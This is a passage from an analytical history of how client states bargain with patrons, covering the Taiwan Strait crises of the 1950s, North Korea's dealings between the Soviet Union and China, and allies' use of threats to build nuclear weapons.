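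The islands mattered much more to Chiang politically. They belonged to a mainland province, so holding them supported his claim to rule all China. His diplomats visited Quemoy before taking up posts abroad. In September 1954 the CIA counted about 38,500 Nationalist troops on Quemoy and its smaller neighbour, and by 1958 there were about 100,000 on the offshore islands as a whole.

Washington had helped turn the islands into military bases. Truman had tried to stop Nationalist raids on the mainland, but Eisenhower encouraged them in 1953, while he was seeking an armistice in Korea. According to *Nuclear Weapons in the Taiwan Strait Part I* (2020), the Nationalists then stepped up their bombing, naval shelling and attacks on shipping, with substantial American help. The CIA trained guerrillas on the Dachens, an island group more than 200 miles north of Taiwan.

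Using Taiwanese archives, Matsumoto (2018), in *Chiang Kai-shek's Vision for Returning to China in the 1950s*, found that American officials urged Taipei to fortify the Dachens and blockade the shipping around them. The Nationalist military was unenthusiastic because it thought the islands' defences were weak. In July 1953 Chiang told the American ambassador, Karl Rankin, that the Communists could take the Dachens at any time, and asked for the US Seventh Fleet to patrol there. Rankin replied the next month that Washington hoped he would make "every effort" to keep them. Matsumoto allows that Chiang may have exaggerated the weakness to get more aid, but Elleman's American sources also record that Admiral Arthur Radford pressed Chiang that July to strengthen the northern islands and found him reluctant.

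Most of this evidence concerns the Dachens, which Chiang later gave up. The evidence helps explain why he felt betrayed when Washington changed its mind, but not why the garrison on Quemoy kept growing after 1955, even though Eisenhower wanted it smaller.

### The crisis of 1954–1955

Chiang reinforced Quemoy and Matsu in August 1954. On 3 September Communist guns fired about 6,000 shells at Quemoy in five hours, killing two Americans. The American service chiefs disagreed about whether to defend the islands, and Eisenhower worried that once the United States got involved, its prestige would be at stake.

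Chiang had first suggested a defence treaty in 1953, but Washington had hesitated to sign one with a government that was still fighting a war. The shelling made a treaty more attractive, and Washington also needed Chiang's cooperation at the United Nations, where his government could have used China's veto to block a ceasefire resolution. The two governments signed the treaty on 2 December. It covered Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores, and would extend to other territory only if both sides agreed.

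In an exchange of notes accompanying the treaty, Chiang agreed not to attack the mainland without American consent, and not to move American-supported forces away from Taiwan if that would weaken its defence. The treaty therefore gave Washington some control over a client it distrusted, which the political scientist Victor Cha sees as a main purpose of such American alliances in Asia.

In January 1955 the Communists captured Yijiangshan, a small island near the Dachens. Defending the Dachens permanently would have tied up two American aircraft carriers. Dulles proposed that Chiang evacuate the Dachens with American help and that the United States publicly promise to help hold Quemoy. Chiang reluctantly agreed, but Washington never made the public promise. The Formosa Resolution, which became law on 29 January, authorised Eisenhower to use force to protect Taiwan, the Pescadores and related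 territory, and left him to decide whether that included Quemoy and Matsu. Dulles told Chiang's foreign minister, but only orally and in confidence, that Washington considered both important to Taiwan's defence.

Chiang then refused to ask for help leaving the Dachens until Washington made its position clear, and said he was prepared to lose the troops there for China's honour. Washington gave him no public promise, and he backed down. Carrying out his threat would have hurt him far more than the Americans, since about 14,000 of his soldiers and guerrillas were on the islands. The US Navy evacuated them in February, along with 14,500 civilians. In March Dulles told Chiang that there could be no "actual present commitment" to Quemoy and Matsu.

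Chiang gained from the crisis a treaty, a resolution that might cover the islands, and a private assurance that they mattered. In return he gave up the Dachens and his freedom to attack the mainland. The treaty is only moderate evidence of his leverage, because Beijing's shelling seems to have done more than his requests to overcome American doubts.

### Why the garrison stayed

Eisenhower cared about the islands mainly because losing them might demoralize the Nationalist army. Many of its soldiers came from the mainland, and Chiang had promised to take them back. If Quemoy fell, or if Washington forced Chiang to abandon it, the soldiers might stop believing him, and Taiwan could then fall without an invasion. The Americans had some reason to fear this, because in 1949 the flagship of Chiang's navy and much of the fleet guarding the Yangzi River had defected to the Communists.

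Burch (2013) argues in *The Taiwan Straits Crisis of 1954-1955* that Eisenhower was unwilling to abandon the islands because of this concern for morale and the fear of giving communism another victory, but that British and domestic opposition kept him from promising to defend them. Burch thinks the resulting vagueness made the crisis last for months when it might have ended within weeks.

Morale was also a convenient argument for Chiang because no American could measure it. In February 1955 Eisenhower told Dulles that he would not force Chiang off Quemoy and Matsu "as long as he deems their possession vital to the spirit and morale" of Taiwan. This let Chiang decide how large C was, and he had an incentive to set it high.

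Eisenhower saw the danger in this and wanted Chiang to treat the islands as expendable outposts. A draft paper that Dulles prepared for Eisenhower compared the islands with Dien Bien Phu, the French base in Vietnam that had started as a temporary position and become a symbol, "so that when it fell, all else fell with it". In April 1955 Eisenhower sent Radford and Walter Robertson, the diplomat who had bargained with Rhee, to ask Chiang to leave Quemoy and Matsu. They offered an American naval blockade of part of the Chinese coast in exchange, but Chiang refused.

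Eisenhower had no good way to make Chiang comply. Forcing a withdrawal might damage morale as much as he feared a defeat would, and withholding arms would weaken Taiwan itself. The exchange of notes gave Eisenhower grounds to object when Chiang moved more troops to the islands, but to enforce it he would have had to threaten one of these steps. The garrison therefore grew, which increased the harm that losing the islands could do.

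### The crisis of 1958

On 23 August 1958 the Communists fired about 40,000 shells at the Quemoy islands. For the next two weeks their artillery and torpedo boats stopped any supplies from landing. Morton Halperin analysed the crisis for RAND in 1966, using classified files and interviews with most of the American decision makers. In his account, Chiang's government wanted above all a major clash between the United States and China. Failing that, it hoped for modern weapons and a firmer American commitment to the islands.

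Washington tried to keep Chiang from learning how much it was willing to do. On 25 August Eisenhower's advisers approved preparations to escort Nationalist supply ships, and Washington ordered the American commander on Taiwan not to tell the Nationalists. Four days later it authorised the escorts and told the Nationalists about them. The Nationalists sharply reduced their own efforts to supply Quemoy as they became more confident of American help.

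American warships began escorting convoys to within three miles of Quemoy on 7 September. The first convoy landed without coming under fire, but shelling stopped the second from unloading anything. Chiang's government repeatedly asked for permission to bomb the mainland. It also warned that Quemoy would soon run out of supplies, that the defenders' morale might break, and that Chiang's forces might have to start bombing if the Americans did not do more. American officials also feared that Chiang's government might despair and make a deal with Beijing.

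These warnings were hard to check because the Nationalists controlled most of the information about Quemoy. Officials in Washington eventually estimated its supplies themselves, using maps and hand calculations. Their figures proved more accurate than Taipei's, but the officials could not be sure of this at the time and had to take the Nationalist figures into account. In the inequality, Chiang could influence p, the chance that the islands would fall without more help, as well as C. By 25 September, as supply operations improved, the Americans had concluded that they could break the blockade without a wider war.

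### How close the United States came to using nuclear weapons

Dulles and the service chiefs had agreed on 2 September that holding Quemoy against an invasion would ultimately require nuclear weapons. Eisenhower kept the nuclear decision for himself but allowed the chiefs to meet a major assault with conventional forces if there was no time to consult him. His advisers had told him that conventional forces would make sense only if nuclear weapons followed almost immediately, so a conventional response would have made it much harder for him to refuse to use nuclear weapons.

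According to History News Network's *Risk of Nuclear War Over Taiwan in 1958 Said to Be Greater*, military leaders pushed for a nuclear first strike on China, and accepted that the Soviet Union might retaliate and that millions might die. An intelligence estimate quoted in Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) predicted that the planned American attacks would probably provoke nuclear attacks on Taiwan and the Seventh Fleet. Defending Quemoy could therefore have led to the destruction of Taiwan, the client the United States was trying to protect.

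Officials accepted such risks partly because they had exaggerated what was at stake. The National Security Council came to equate losing Quemoy with the collapse of the whole American position in the western Pacific. Halperin calls such predictions "patently absurd in retrospect". He thinks officials avoided the more careful claim, that losing Quemoy would make Taiwan harder to hold, because it would have raised the question of how much harder, which nobody could answer.

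Historians disagree about when the danger was greatest. Halperin reports that Eisenhower and his chief advisers apparently believed they had come quite close to ordering nuclear strikes in 1958. In an interview with the National Security Archive (2021), he added that Eisenhower had decided to help defend Quemoy without consulting Congress or the public. But *Nuclear Weapons in the Taiwan Strait Part I* argues that the worst danger came in the spring of 1955, and that Eisenhower withdrew the nuclear preparations during the 1958 crisis. Citing Chinese and Soviet archives, it also argues that Beijing never intended to attack Taiwan or the Pescadores in these years. If so, the Americans greatly overestimated the danger of invasion, although their fear of a collapse in morale did not depend on an invasion.

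### What Dulles and Chiang agreed

On 6 October Beijing announced a one-week ceasefire on condition that the United States stopped its escorts. Chiang's government wanted them to continue, but Washington saw no military need for them and ended them. Dulles thought he had stretched the patience of Congress, the public and America's allies as far as it would go, and that Chiang would have to make some concessions in return.

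Dulles arrived in Taipei on 21 October, mainly to make Chiang's policy look less warlike, though the State Department's records of the talks also include a discussion of possible American nuclear strikes. He wanted Chiang to declare the civil war over. Chiang refused, but he publicly renounced force as his means of returning to the mainland. He also agreed to cut the Quemoy garrison slightly in return for more American firepower on the islands.

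During the crisis Chiang gained escorts, landing craft, heavy howitzers and aircraft armed with Sidewinder missiles. The United States also came close to publicly committing itself to defend Quemoy. But Chiang did not get a war with China, permission to bomb the mainland or an extension of the treaty to the islands. In exchange for a token cut in the garrison, Dulles gave him guns that made it easier for the remaining troops to stay.

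### Did Chiang try to entrap the United States?

Halperin concludes that Chiang's government tried to draw the United States into a war with China, at least in 1958. He cites its requests to bomb the mainland and its half-hearted effort to resupply Quemoy, which kept the island in danger and the Americans involved. But incompetence may explain part of the poor resupply effort, since the Nationalists handled the first escorted landing so badly that American officers wanted to pause the convoys for training. Halperin also relied mostly on American files and witnesses, many of whom already distrusted Chiang. He concedes that Chiang's government kept to the letter and even the spirit of its agreements with Washington. It asked to bomb the mainland but did not do so, perhaps because it feared the Americans would abandon the islands if they thought it was trying to start a war.

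The Taiwanese documents make Chiang's intentions look more mixed. He told Vice President Nixon in 1953 that the Soviet Union would not openly intervene if the Nationalists attacked the mainland. Matsumoto finds it hard to judge whether Chiang said this to draw the Americans in or because he believed it. American officers also gave him reason to hope. In January 1955, just before Washington asked Chiang to leave the Dachens, one officer told him of his disappointment that the Nationalists had not retaliated for an attack there.

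Chiang was also in indirect contact with Beijing. *Inside the Asian Cold War Intrigues* (Xiao and Lin, 2018) uses his diaries and CIA files to trace secret messages between Beijing and Taipei before and during the 1958 crisis. The go-between was Cao Juren, a journalist in Hong Kong who had once worked for Chiang's son. When Chiang first read Cao's letters in 1955, he wrote that he could "hardly bear to read them". But on 6 October 1958 he wrote that he was surprised Beijing had kept its promise to stop the shelling.

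Xiao and Lin argue that these contacts led to a tacit understanding about the islands. Both governments had a reason to leave the islands in Nationalist hands, because this tied Taiwan to the mainland and made it harder for other countries to treat Taiwan as a separate state. This partly supports the American fear that Chiang might deal with Beijing, but not the idea that he was about to surrender. It also makes his request for escorts after 6 October look suspicious, since escorts would have ended the ceasefire. He may have wanted to keep the Americans involved, but he may also have refused to let Beijing decide how he supplied his troops.

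Chiang probably tried to entrap the United States in 1958, but he was exploiting a crisis that Beijing had started. There is less reason to think he built up the garrison for that purpose, since he had political reasons to hold the islands and Washington had once encouraged him to use them. Whatever his intentions, the garrison did more to entangle the Americans than anything he did during the crisis, because it made them afraid to let Quemoy fall.

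Fear of entrapment kept American officials from clearly promising to defend Quemoy. Many believed that such a promise would lead Chiang either to stop supplying the island himself or to provoke a war. But avoiding a clear promise risked encouraging Beijing to attack, and Halperin thinks Beijing began the bombardment because it saw a good chance that the United States would let the island fall. Another reason Beijing received no warning was that Dulles, the only official below Eisenhower with the authority to give one, had been on holiday for most of the two weeks before the shelling began.

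## North Korea between Moscow and Beijing

North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, had two patrons on his borders, the Soviet Union and China, and they were rivals from the late 1950s. Chiang Kai-shek had no second patron who could arm and protect him, although American officials feared in 1958 that he might make a deal with Beijing.

A client loses less by leaving its patron when a second possible patron exists. Suppose a client would lose 15 by meeting its patron's demand. If it has nowhere else to go, it would lose 60 by leaving, so it gives in, and any threat to leave is a bluff. If a rival patron would make up 50 of that loss, the client would lose only 10 by leaving, and its threat becomes believable. This raises p in the bargaining inequality. C usually rises too, since a rival would gain the client. If p goes from 0.05 to 0.5 and C from 20 to 40, the patron's expected loss from refusing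 goes from 1 to 20.

Playing two patrons against each other works only if they do not coordinate their terms and each wants to deny the client to the other. If both make the same demand, the client cannot escape it by changing sides. If one patron does not mind losing the client, it has no reason to make a better offer. The client must also be free to change sides. East Germany under Ulbricht was not, because a Soviet army was stationed there, whereas North Korea had no foreign troops on its territory after 1958.

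### The joint intervention of 1956

In February 1956 Nikita Khrushchev told the world's communist parties to give up cults of personality. Kim, who had built one of the most elaborate, ignored the instruction. *Dependence and Mistrust* (Weathersby, 2008) describes how critics within Kim's party planned to challenge him with help from the Soviet embassy in Pyongyang. At a party meeting in August, Kim's supporters outvoted the critics and expelled their leaders, several of whom fled to China.

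Moscow and Beijing responded jointly in September by sending two senior officials to Pyongyang: Anastas Mikoyan of the Soviet leadership and Peng Dehuai, who had commanded China's troops in the Korean War. They made Kim call a new meeting, criticise himself and reinstate his opponents. He could not play one patron against the other because both wanted the same thing, and China still had fifteen divisions in his country.

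Kim also lost Chinese aid because of his defiance. According to *China and the Post-War Reconstruction of North Korea, 1953-1961* (Shen and Xia, 2012), China refused him another 50 million yuan that September. When he asked for 200,000 tons of grain for 1957, China first offered 90,000 and eventually agreed to 150,000. In November Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador that Kim might follow Tito, who had led Yugoslavia out of the Soviet camp, or even Hungary's Imre Nagy. Mao suggested that the Chinese troops in Korea could help Kim "correct his mistakes".

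But Moscow and Beijing did not keep up the pressure. The Hungarian uprising that autumn distracted them and made Khrushchev's reforms look dangerous, and Kim expelled his opponents again. Together they had forced him to back down within weeks, but they would have had to stay united to make him keep his word.

### How the bidding began

Both patrons had given North Korea generous aid before they became rivals. In September 1953 the Soviet Union promised $250 million for reconstruction. Two months later China cancelled a war debt of about $360 million and promised a gift of $400 million for the years 1954 to 1957. Shen and Xia think Mao offered the Chinese aid to repair relations damaged by wartime quarrels. They disagree with historians who see it as a bid for influence at Moscow's expense, because China itself relied heavily on Soviet help. If they are right, Kim did not win this aid by having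 two patrons.

The true size of China's aid to North Korea is uncertain. According to Soviet statistics, North Korea had received only $225 million in free aid from China by April 1960, compared with $325 million from the Soviet Union, which had also lent it $900 million at low interest. China's own figures are higher, which may be partly because they count promised aid and cancelled debt.

Real competition began in 1957, when Mao came to see himself as a joint leader of the communist world and wanted supporters. In July the Soviet leaders refused to give North Korea more time to repay a $60 million loan. In September a North Korean delegation went to Beijing expecting little and came home with most of what it needed. In November Mao apologised to Kim for the intervention of 1956 and offered to withdraw the Chinese troops, the last of whom left in 1958.

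Kim responded by copying Mao's policies. According to Bridgham's study for the CIA, *Sino-Soviet Competition in North Korea* (1961), North Korea merged some 13,000 collective farms into 3,800 larger units in the autumn of 1958, soon after China began to organise its peasants into communes. Kim praised the communes on a visit to China. But Moscow objected to China's claim to have found a faster road to communism, and North Korea ignored the communes throughout 1960. Bridgham thinks the Chinese model attracted Kim, so Kim may have copied it out of conviction rather than in return for aid.

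From 1959 his gestures towards one patron or the other and the aid he received followed each other closely.

| Date | What Kim had done | What he received |
|---|---|---|
| March 1959 | Praised Khrushchev's policies and accepted his criticism | Soviet equipment and technical aid worth $125 million |
| August 1960 | Attacked Mao at a party meeting and promised to stand by Moscow | Cancellation of $190 million in Soviet military loans and a delay in repaying $35 million |
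| October 1960 | Sent a delegation to Beijing at China's invitation | Chinese loans of $105 million for 1961 to 1964 |
| December 1960 | Stayed away from Soviet anniversary celebrations after attending Chinese ones | A Soviet promise to expand a steelworks and build two power stations and an oil refinery |
| July 1961 | Visited Moscow and then Beijing | A defence treaty with each |

In May 1960 Kim went secretly to Beijing and took China's side in its ideological quarrel with Khrushchev. The Soviet leaders then invited him to Moscow, gave him the minutes of Mao's remarks about Tito and Nagy, and blamed China entirely for the 1956 intervention. Kim responded by attacking Mao, telling his party that China wanted to turn Korea into a colony and that he would never trust the Chinese again. Within three months his officials were in Beijing negotiating a loan. Although China was suffering a terrible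 famine, its premier, Zhou Enlai, told them they could put off repaying earlier loans for ten or twenty years, or leave the debt to later generations.

In July 1961 China quickly matched a Soviet defence treaty with North Korea. Kim had long wanted the Soviet treaty, and on 28 June, the day before he left to sign it, he proposed one to China too. His officials gave the Chinese the Soviet draft. He signed in Moscow on 6 July and in Beijing on 11 July. Both patrons promised to help North Korea if it was attacked, but the Soviet treaty ran for ten years and the Chinese one had no end date. Shen and Xia consider the Chinese guarantee stronger.

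They still attribute the Chinese treaty to China's own strategy, not to Kim's diplomatic skill. Mao had written in March 1960 that China should agree if North Korea wanted an alliance. By Baldwin's test, then, Kim's leverage probably explains the treaty's speed and generous terms better than it explains the treaty's existence. But this kind of leverage does not take much skill, since Kim only had to let China see what the Soviet Union was offering.

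### What tilting cost

In October 1961 Khrushchev renewed his attack on Stalin's cult of personality. Kim took it as an attack on himself and told his party to resist "revisionism", the term Khrushchev's communist critics used for his policies. Moscow suspended its yearly supply of 100,000 tons of grain and demanded goods North Korea owed. Kim turned to China, but Mao's economic campaign, the Great Leap Forward, had ended in disaster. When Kim's officials asked for steel tubes and 100,000 spindles that December, the Chinese had to tell them to come and remove spindles from idle textile mills. China canceled all of North Korea's debt, although China itself still owed the Soviet Union about $300 million.

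A rival patron therefore has to be able to replace what the client would lose. If China could have made up only 20 of the 60 in the earlier example, Kim would have lost 40 by leaving Moscow, so he should have accepted any demand that left him 15 worse off. He tilted toward China anyway, probably because he might have lost power if he had given up his personality cult.

Kim was careful not to break with Moscow completely, as Albania did. That autumn he advised an Albanian visitor to make peace with Khrushchev, because "we have to tip our hat to him". Weathersby notes that Moscow kept its uranium specialists in North Korea after withdrawing those in China, because it feared driving Kim into the Chinese camp.

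Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964, and the new Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, went to Pyongyang in February 1965 to repair relations. Kim then fell out with China during the Cultural Revolution, when Mao's young Red Guards denounced him as a revisionist. Tilting toward Moscow also had drawbacks. In May 1968 Kim told a Soviet visitor that North Korea had missed its economic targets partly because China had not delivered enough coke and coal. He also asked for an air route to the Soviet Union that avoided China, where Red Guards might insult his officials if a plane had to land.

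While Kim was on such bad terms with China, he could not easily threaten to side with it. After North Korea seized the *Pueblo* in January 1968 without consulting Moscow, he invoked the 1961 treaty and asked for Soviet help if war came. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told Kim's defence minister that the treaty would not draw the Soviet Union into a war with the United States, and North Korea softened its public statements. But Moscow did not come close to repeating the 1956 intervention. Weathersby attributes this restraint to Moscow's fear of China. Kim could always reconcile with Beijing, and he did in 1970.

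### When the bidding stopped

Mikhail Gorbachev restored relations with China in May 1989. Weathersby (2025), in *North Korea's Relations with Russia*, argues that this left North Korea unable to play its patrons against each other. In September 1990 the Soviet Union recognised South Korea in exchange for about $3 billion in cash and credit. North Korea had threatened to build nuclear weapons and to recognise Soviet republics that wanted independence. These threats so angered the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, that he brought the date of recognition forward by three months. Moscow then demanded hard currency for its oil, and by 1993 North Korea's imports from Russia had fallen to a tenth of their late-1980s level.

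The end of the Sino-Soviet rivalry was probably only one cause. Gorbachev had also stopped seeing the United States as a mortal threat, so he had less need of a buffer in Korea, and his government was running out of money. Moscow also had a choice of partners. After thirty years in which Moscow and Beijing had competed for its allegiance, North Korea now had to compete with South Korea for Soviet favour.

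### Clients with only one patron

Breakaway territories are usually worse off than North Korea was in 1990, because few governments will deal with a state they do not recognise. ‘No longer what you used to be’ (Caspersen and Gueudet, 2024) calls this a "patronage monopoly" and examines two clients that fell out with their only patron. Republika Srpska, the Bosnian Serb entity, fell out with Serbia after Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, accepted the 1995 Dayton peace agreement against the wishes of Bosnian Serb leaders. Nagorno Karabakh, an Armenian-held enclave in Azerbaijan, fell out with Armenia after Armenia failed to protect it in the 2020 war.

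Both clients still had some leverage because they controlled local institutions. Milošević needed Bosnian Serb officials to carry out the peace agreement, and they sabotaged the transfer of Serb-held parts of Sarajevo by spreading alarm and organising an exodus of the Serb inhabitants. But after their leader, Radovan Karadžić, openly challenged Milošević, foreign officials called for Karadžić's removal and Milošević helped bring it about. In April 2022, Karabakh's leaders publicly condemned Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, for hinting at concessions to Azerbaijan, and he reportedly gave them private assurances. But he also reminded Karabakh's members of parliament that Armenia paid their salaries, and in May 2023 he said that Armenia was ready to recognise the enclave as part of Azerbaijan.

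Caspersen and Gueudet conclude that both relationships became less hierarchical. The evidence supports this, but much of the change came from the patrons' decline. Milošević was losing his grip on power, and Armenia had lost a war. The clients could embarrass or delay their patrons but could not change their aims.

Russia was Armenia's own patron and had no reason to offer Karabakh more than Armenia did, even though it seemed to be the enclave's second patron. Russia had sent 2,000 peacekeepers, and Karabakh's authorities made Russian an official language to win favour. But when Azerbaijan attacked in September 2023, the peacekeepers did not intervene, and the Armenian population fled.

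### Russia and China today

North Korea again has two patrons. On 19 June 2024 Kim Jong Un signed a treaty with Vladimir Putin in which Russia promised help "with all means in its possession without delay" if North Korea suffered an armed invasion. The treaty restored a guarantee that North Korea had lost after the Cold War, and North Korea's 1961 treaty with China remains in force. Russia has also supplied oil, food and drone technology and blocked new United Nations sanctions. South Korea's central bank estimates that the North's economy grew by 3.7 percent in 2024, its fastest rate in eight years.

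Much of Russia's support for North Korea looks like payment, since North Korean troops have fought for Russia in its war against Ukraine. There is less evidence that China is bidding against Russia. At a military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, Xi Jinping stood between Kim and Putin, with the other foreign leaders in rows behind them. Weathersby thinks that Kim's ties with Russia have raised his standing in China and that he may be regaining the position between Moscow and Beijing that his grandfather had.

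But China gives up little by offering Kim a place at a parade, and Moscow and Beijing, which once competed to lead world communism, are now partners against the United States. Better evidence of leverage would be China improving its aid or trade terms in response to a Russian offer, as happened in 1960. Russia's interest in North Korea may also fade when the war in Ukraine ends or Putin leaves office, so Kim has reason to get what he can now.

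Kim has another source of leverage over China that does not depend on a rival patron. If his government collapsed, refugees might cross into China, its nuclear weapons might fall into unknown hands, and a united Korea allied with the United States could bring American troops to the Chinese border. C is therefore very large, and Beijing cannot easily threaten to cut off aid, just as Washington could not in Saigon. But fear of collapse is more useful for protecting a minimum of aid than for winning more, because China only has to keep the government in power. Russian help gives Kim an alternative to China, but it may also weaken this leverage, because it makes his collapse less likely and so gives China less reason to provide aid to prevent it.

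## Threats to build nuclear weapons

A client without a second patron may still be able to protect itself by building nuclear weapons. It can bargain with this possibility years before it has a weapon, by letting its patron know that it may build one unless it gets more troops, a firmer promise of protection or something else it wants.

The patron in most of these cases has been the United States, which has opposed almost every new nuclear arsenal, including those of its friends. In *Playing With Proliferation*, Tristan Volpe (2024) explains why American officials have usually been so worried about allies getting the bomb. An ally with a bomb might provoke a crisis and pull the United States into it. Its arsenal would probably be small and easy to destroy, so the ally might fire early for fear of losing it. Its neighbours might also want bombs. Eisenhower was less worried than most presidents,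 and thought that West Germany's potential to build a bomb helped to keep the Soviet Union in check.

To win concessions by threatening to build nuclear weapons, a client must convince its patron that it will build them if the patron refuses and stop if the patron agrees. The more it does to make the threat believable, the harder it is to convince the patron that it will stop. It must also avoid provoking the patron into imposing sanctions, or an enemy into bombing its nuclear facilities, while it bargains.

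### Why a half-finished programme may be worth most

As with a failing client, a concession may reduce the danger without removing it, so the bargaining inequality needs a second probability. Let p be the chance that the client builds the bomb if the patron refuses, and q the chance that it builds the bomb even if the patron pays. The patron concedes when

D + F < (p − q) × C

Suppose the patron would lose 100 if its client built a bomb and 15 if it conceded to the client's demands. A client with a few scientists and no plant might have a 5% chance of building a bomb if the patron refuses and a 2% chance if it concedes. Conceding would reduce the expected loss from a bomb by only 3, so the patron refuses. For a client that has just learned to make bomb fuel, the chances might be 40% and 10%. Conceding would then reduce the expected loss by 30, so the patron concedes. For a client only months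 from a bomb, the chances might be 80% and 70%. The danger is much greater, but conceding would reduce the expected loss by only 10, so the patron refuses again.

The numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern Volpe describes, in which leverage rises with nuclear capability and then falls. He puts the peak around the point where a country can first produce fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb. Before that, the patron can often stop the programme on its own by blocking equipment imports, and it may doubt that the client is serious. Saudi officials have threatened for more than a decade to match Iran's nuclear programme but have taken few steps to do so.

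Once a nuclear programme has advanced past the point where it gives the client the most leverage, a promise to stop becomes harder to make and harder to believe. The client has more to dismantle and must let inspectors see more of what remains. It has also created a group of scientists, officers and officials who want the programme to continue. Under its 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran gave up almost two-thirds of its working centrifuges and most of its enriched uranium. Its supreme leader had to step in repeatedly to contain opposition at home. North Korea's promise was easier to make in 1994, when it obtained promises of energy aid for freezing a programme that had not yet produced much plutonium.

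Iran's case shows that a deal is still possible well beyond the peak. But Iran and North Korea were adversaries of the United States, and Japan is a better example of a client. In the 1960s its leaders hinted that they might keep the nuclear option open, and they joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) only after Washington had strengthened its security commitments and agreed to return Okinawa. Protests in Okinawa also threatened American use of the bases there, which gave Washington another strong reason to return it, so it is hard to say how much the nuclear hints added.

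The theory may also have been fitted to its cases. In *Atomic Leverage*, Volpe (2017) located the limits of the best range from actual nuclear programmes, so later cases should test the theory better than the ones that helped to shape it.

### Using a small arsenal to summon a patron

A client that already has a few nuclear weapons can use them to press its patron for help, a strategy the political scientist Vipin Narang calls a catalytic posture. The client usually keeps its weapons secret, but in a crisis it lets its patron see that it is preparing to use them, hoping to frighten the patron into sending arms or restraining the enemy. The arsenal does not have to be large enough to defeat the enemy, but the patron must notice the preparations and care about the result.

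South Africa left the clearest evidence of such a plan. President F. W. de Klerk revealed in 1993 that the country had built six nuclear bombs. In an emergency, he said, it had intended to tell the United States or another major power about them confidentially to persuade that power to intervene. South Africa never tried this, so the case shows that a government can plan a catalytic strategy but not whether the strategy works.

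Narang also counts Israel in 1973 as a case, but the evidence is disputed. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October and made alarming gains. A ministerial aide said decades later that Defence Minister Moshe Dayan had proposed the next day to prepare a nuclear demonstration, and that Prime Minister Golda Meir had refused. The journalist Seymour Hersh claimed in 1991 that Israel had armed nuclear missiles and used them to blackmail Nixon into a large airlift of weapons, which began on 14 October. A 2013 study for the research organisation CNA concluded that Israel probably took some precautionary steps with its nuclear forces, but found little sign that it meant them as a message to Washington or that they influenced American policy. Nixon also had a separate reason to act, because the Soviet Union had begun its own airlift to Egypt and Syria several days before the American one.

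Pakistan's case is similar. In May 1990, when unrest in Kashmir had raised fears of war with India, President George H. W. Bush sent his deputy national security adviser, Robert Gates, to calm both governments. Narang sees this as a response to Pakistani nuclear signals, and Hersh reported that Pakistan had readied its weapons. American diplomats serving in the region then later said they knew of no good evidence for this, and the danger of a conventional war was reason enough for the trip. However, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) treats nuclear signals in South Asia since 2000 as attempts to influence outside powers as well as the enemy.

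Pakistan lost much of its leverage over the United States after the Soviet army left Afghanistan. During the 1980s, the United States had tolerated Pakistan's nuclear programme because it needed Pakistan's help against that army. American law allowed most aid to continue only if the president certified that Pakistan had no nuclear device. In October 1990, President George H. W. Bush would no longer do so, and most aid stopped.

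### Three programmes the United States opposed

Many scholars argue that alliances prevent the spread of nuclear weapons by making clients feel safe. Gene Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that this may not be enough, and that the patron may also have to threaten to abandon a client that builds the bomb. Nicholas Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, thinks this helps explain why 12 of the 27 American clients in Gerzhoy's count explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection, since a client can never be sure that protection will last.

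In *Atomic Assurance* (2018), Alexander Lanoszka is more sceptical of such threats. He argues that clients judge a patron's promise mainly by the troops it keeps on their soil, so a threat to remove the troops gives them another reason to want the bomb. In his view, a patron does better to threaten to withhold loans, technology or reactor fuel.

West Germany is the most disputed case. In 1956, news reports that Eisenhower might withdraw large numbers of troops alarmed its chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, and by the end of 1957 his government had joined France and Italy in a secret nuclear weapons project. Charles de Gaulle cancelled the project when he returned to power in France in 1958. West Germany did not start another, but it built up a civil nuclear industry and resisted a non-proliferation treaty. Its politicians also warned that nationalism would grow if their allies treated the country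 as second-class.

To reassure West Germany, the United States kept six divisions there and proposed a NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several countries. Britain and France disliked the fleet and the Soviet Union opposed it, so Washington dropped the idea. West Germany instead got a permanent seat on NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where members discuss nuclear plans but do not control the weapons. This was much less than it had asked for. Volpe counts the seat as a gain from nuclear leverage, while Lanoszka sees it as a defeat because it marked the end of nuclear sharing.

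According to Lanoszka, the argument that threats of abandonment worked depends heavily on a conversation in February 1968. Walt Rostow, the American national security adviser, told a leading West German politician, Rainer Barzel, that if his country built its own bomb it would tear the alliance apart and face a period in which "you might well be destroyed". But West Germany had already decided against a national arsenal, and Barzel seems to have left the warning out of his report to Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger. Kiesinger never signed the NPT. His successor, Willy Brandt, signed it in November 1969, soon after taking office, because he wanted better relations with Eastern Europe. American officials were applying little pressure by then. Still, both chancellors believed that West Germany could not hold out alone against the superpowers. Its dependence limited what it could do, even if no particular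 threat explains when it signed.

South Korea is stronger evidence that pressure can stop a programme. In 1970 Nixon announced the withdrawal of one of the two American divisions there, which cut troops from about 61,000 to 40,000. President Park Chung-hee protested, set up two agencies to study nuclear weapons, and began a programme in 1972. He kept it secret, so at first it was more a precaution against abandonment than a bargaining threat. After the Americans found out in late 1974, he said publicly that South Korea would have to build the bomb if it lost American nuclear protection.

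Park could not yet make fissile material, and Washington kept him from learning how. It pressed France to withdraw from a deal for a reprocessing plant, which would have extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel, and threatened to stop financing a nuclear power station. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and gave up the plant. Later interviews suggest that American officials also threatened the alliance, but Lanoszka found no document that clearly records such a threat. The British ambassador noted at the time that his American colleague had threatened to cut off economic aid and remove American nuclear weapons from Korea.

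President Ford reassured Park by keeping the remaining troops in place and supplying better weapons. But Ford had promised in November 1974 that the troops would stay, shortly before the American embassy reported the nuclear weapons programme, so he probably did not make that promise in return for Park ending it. After President Carter announced in 1977 that he would withdraw all American ground troops, South Korean ministers began to talk about the bomb again. Carter eventually abandoned the withdrawal, but Congress and his own generals had also opposed it, and new intelligence showed that North Korea's army was larger than he had thought. South Korean scientists carried out forbidden nuclear experiments into the early 1980s.

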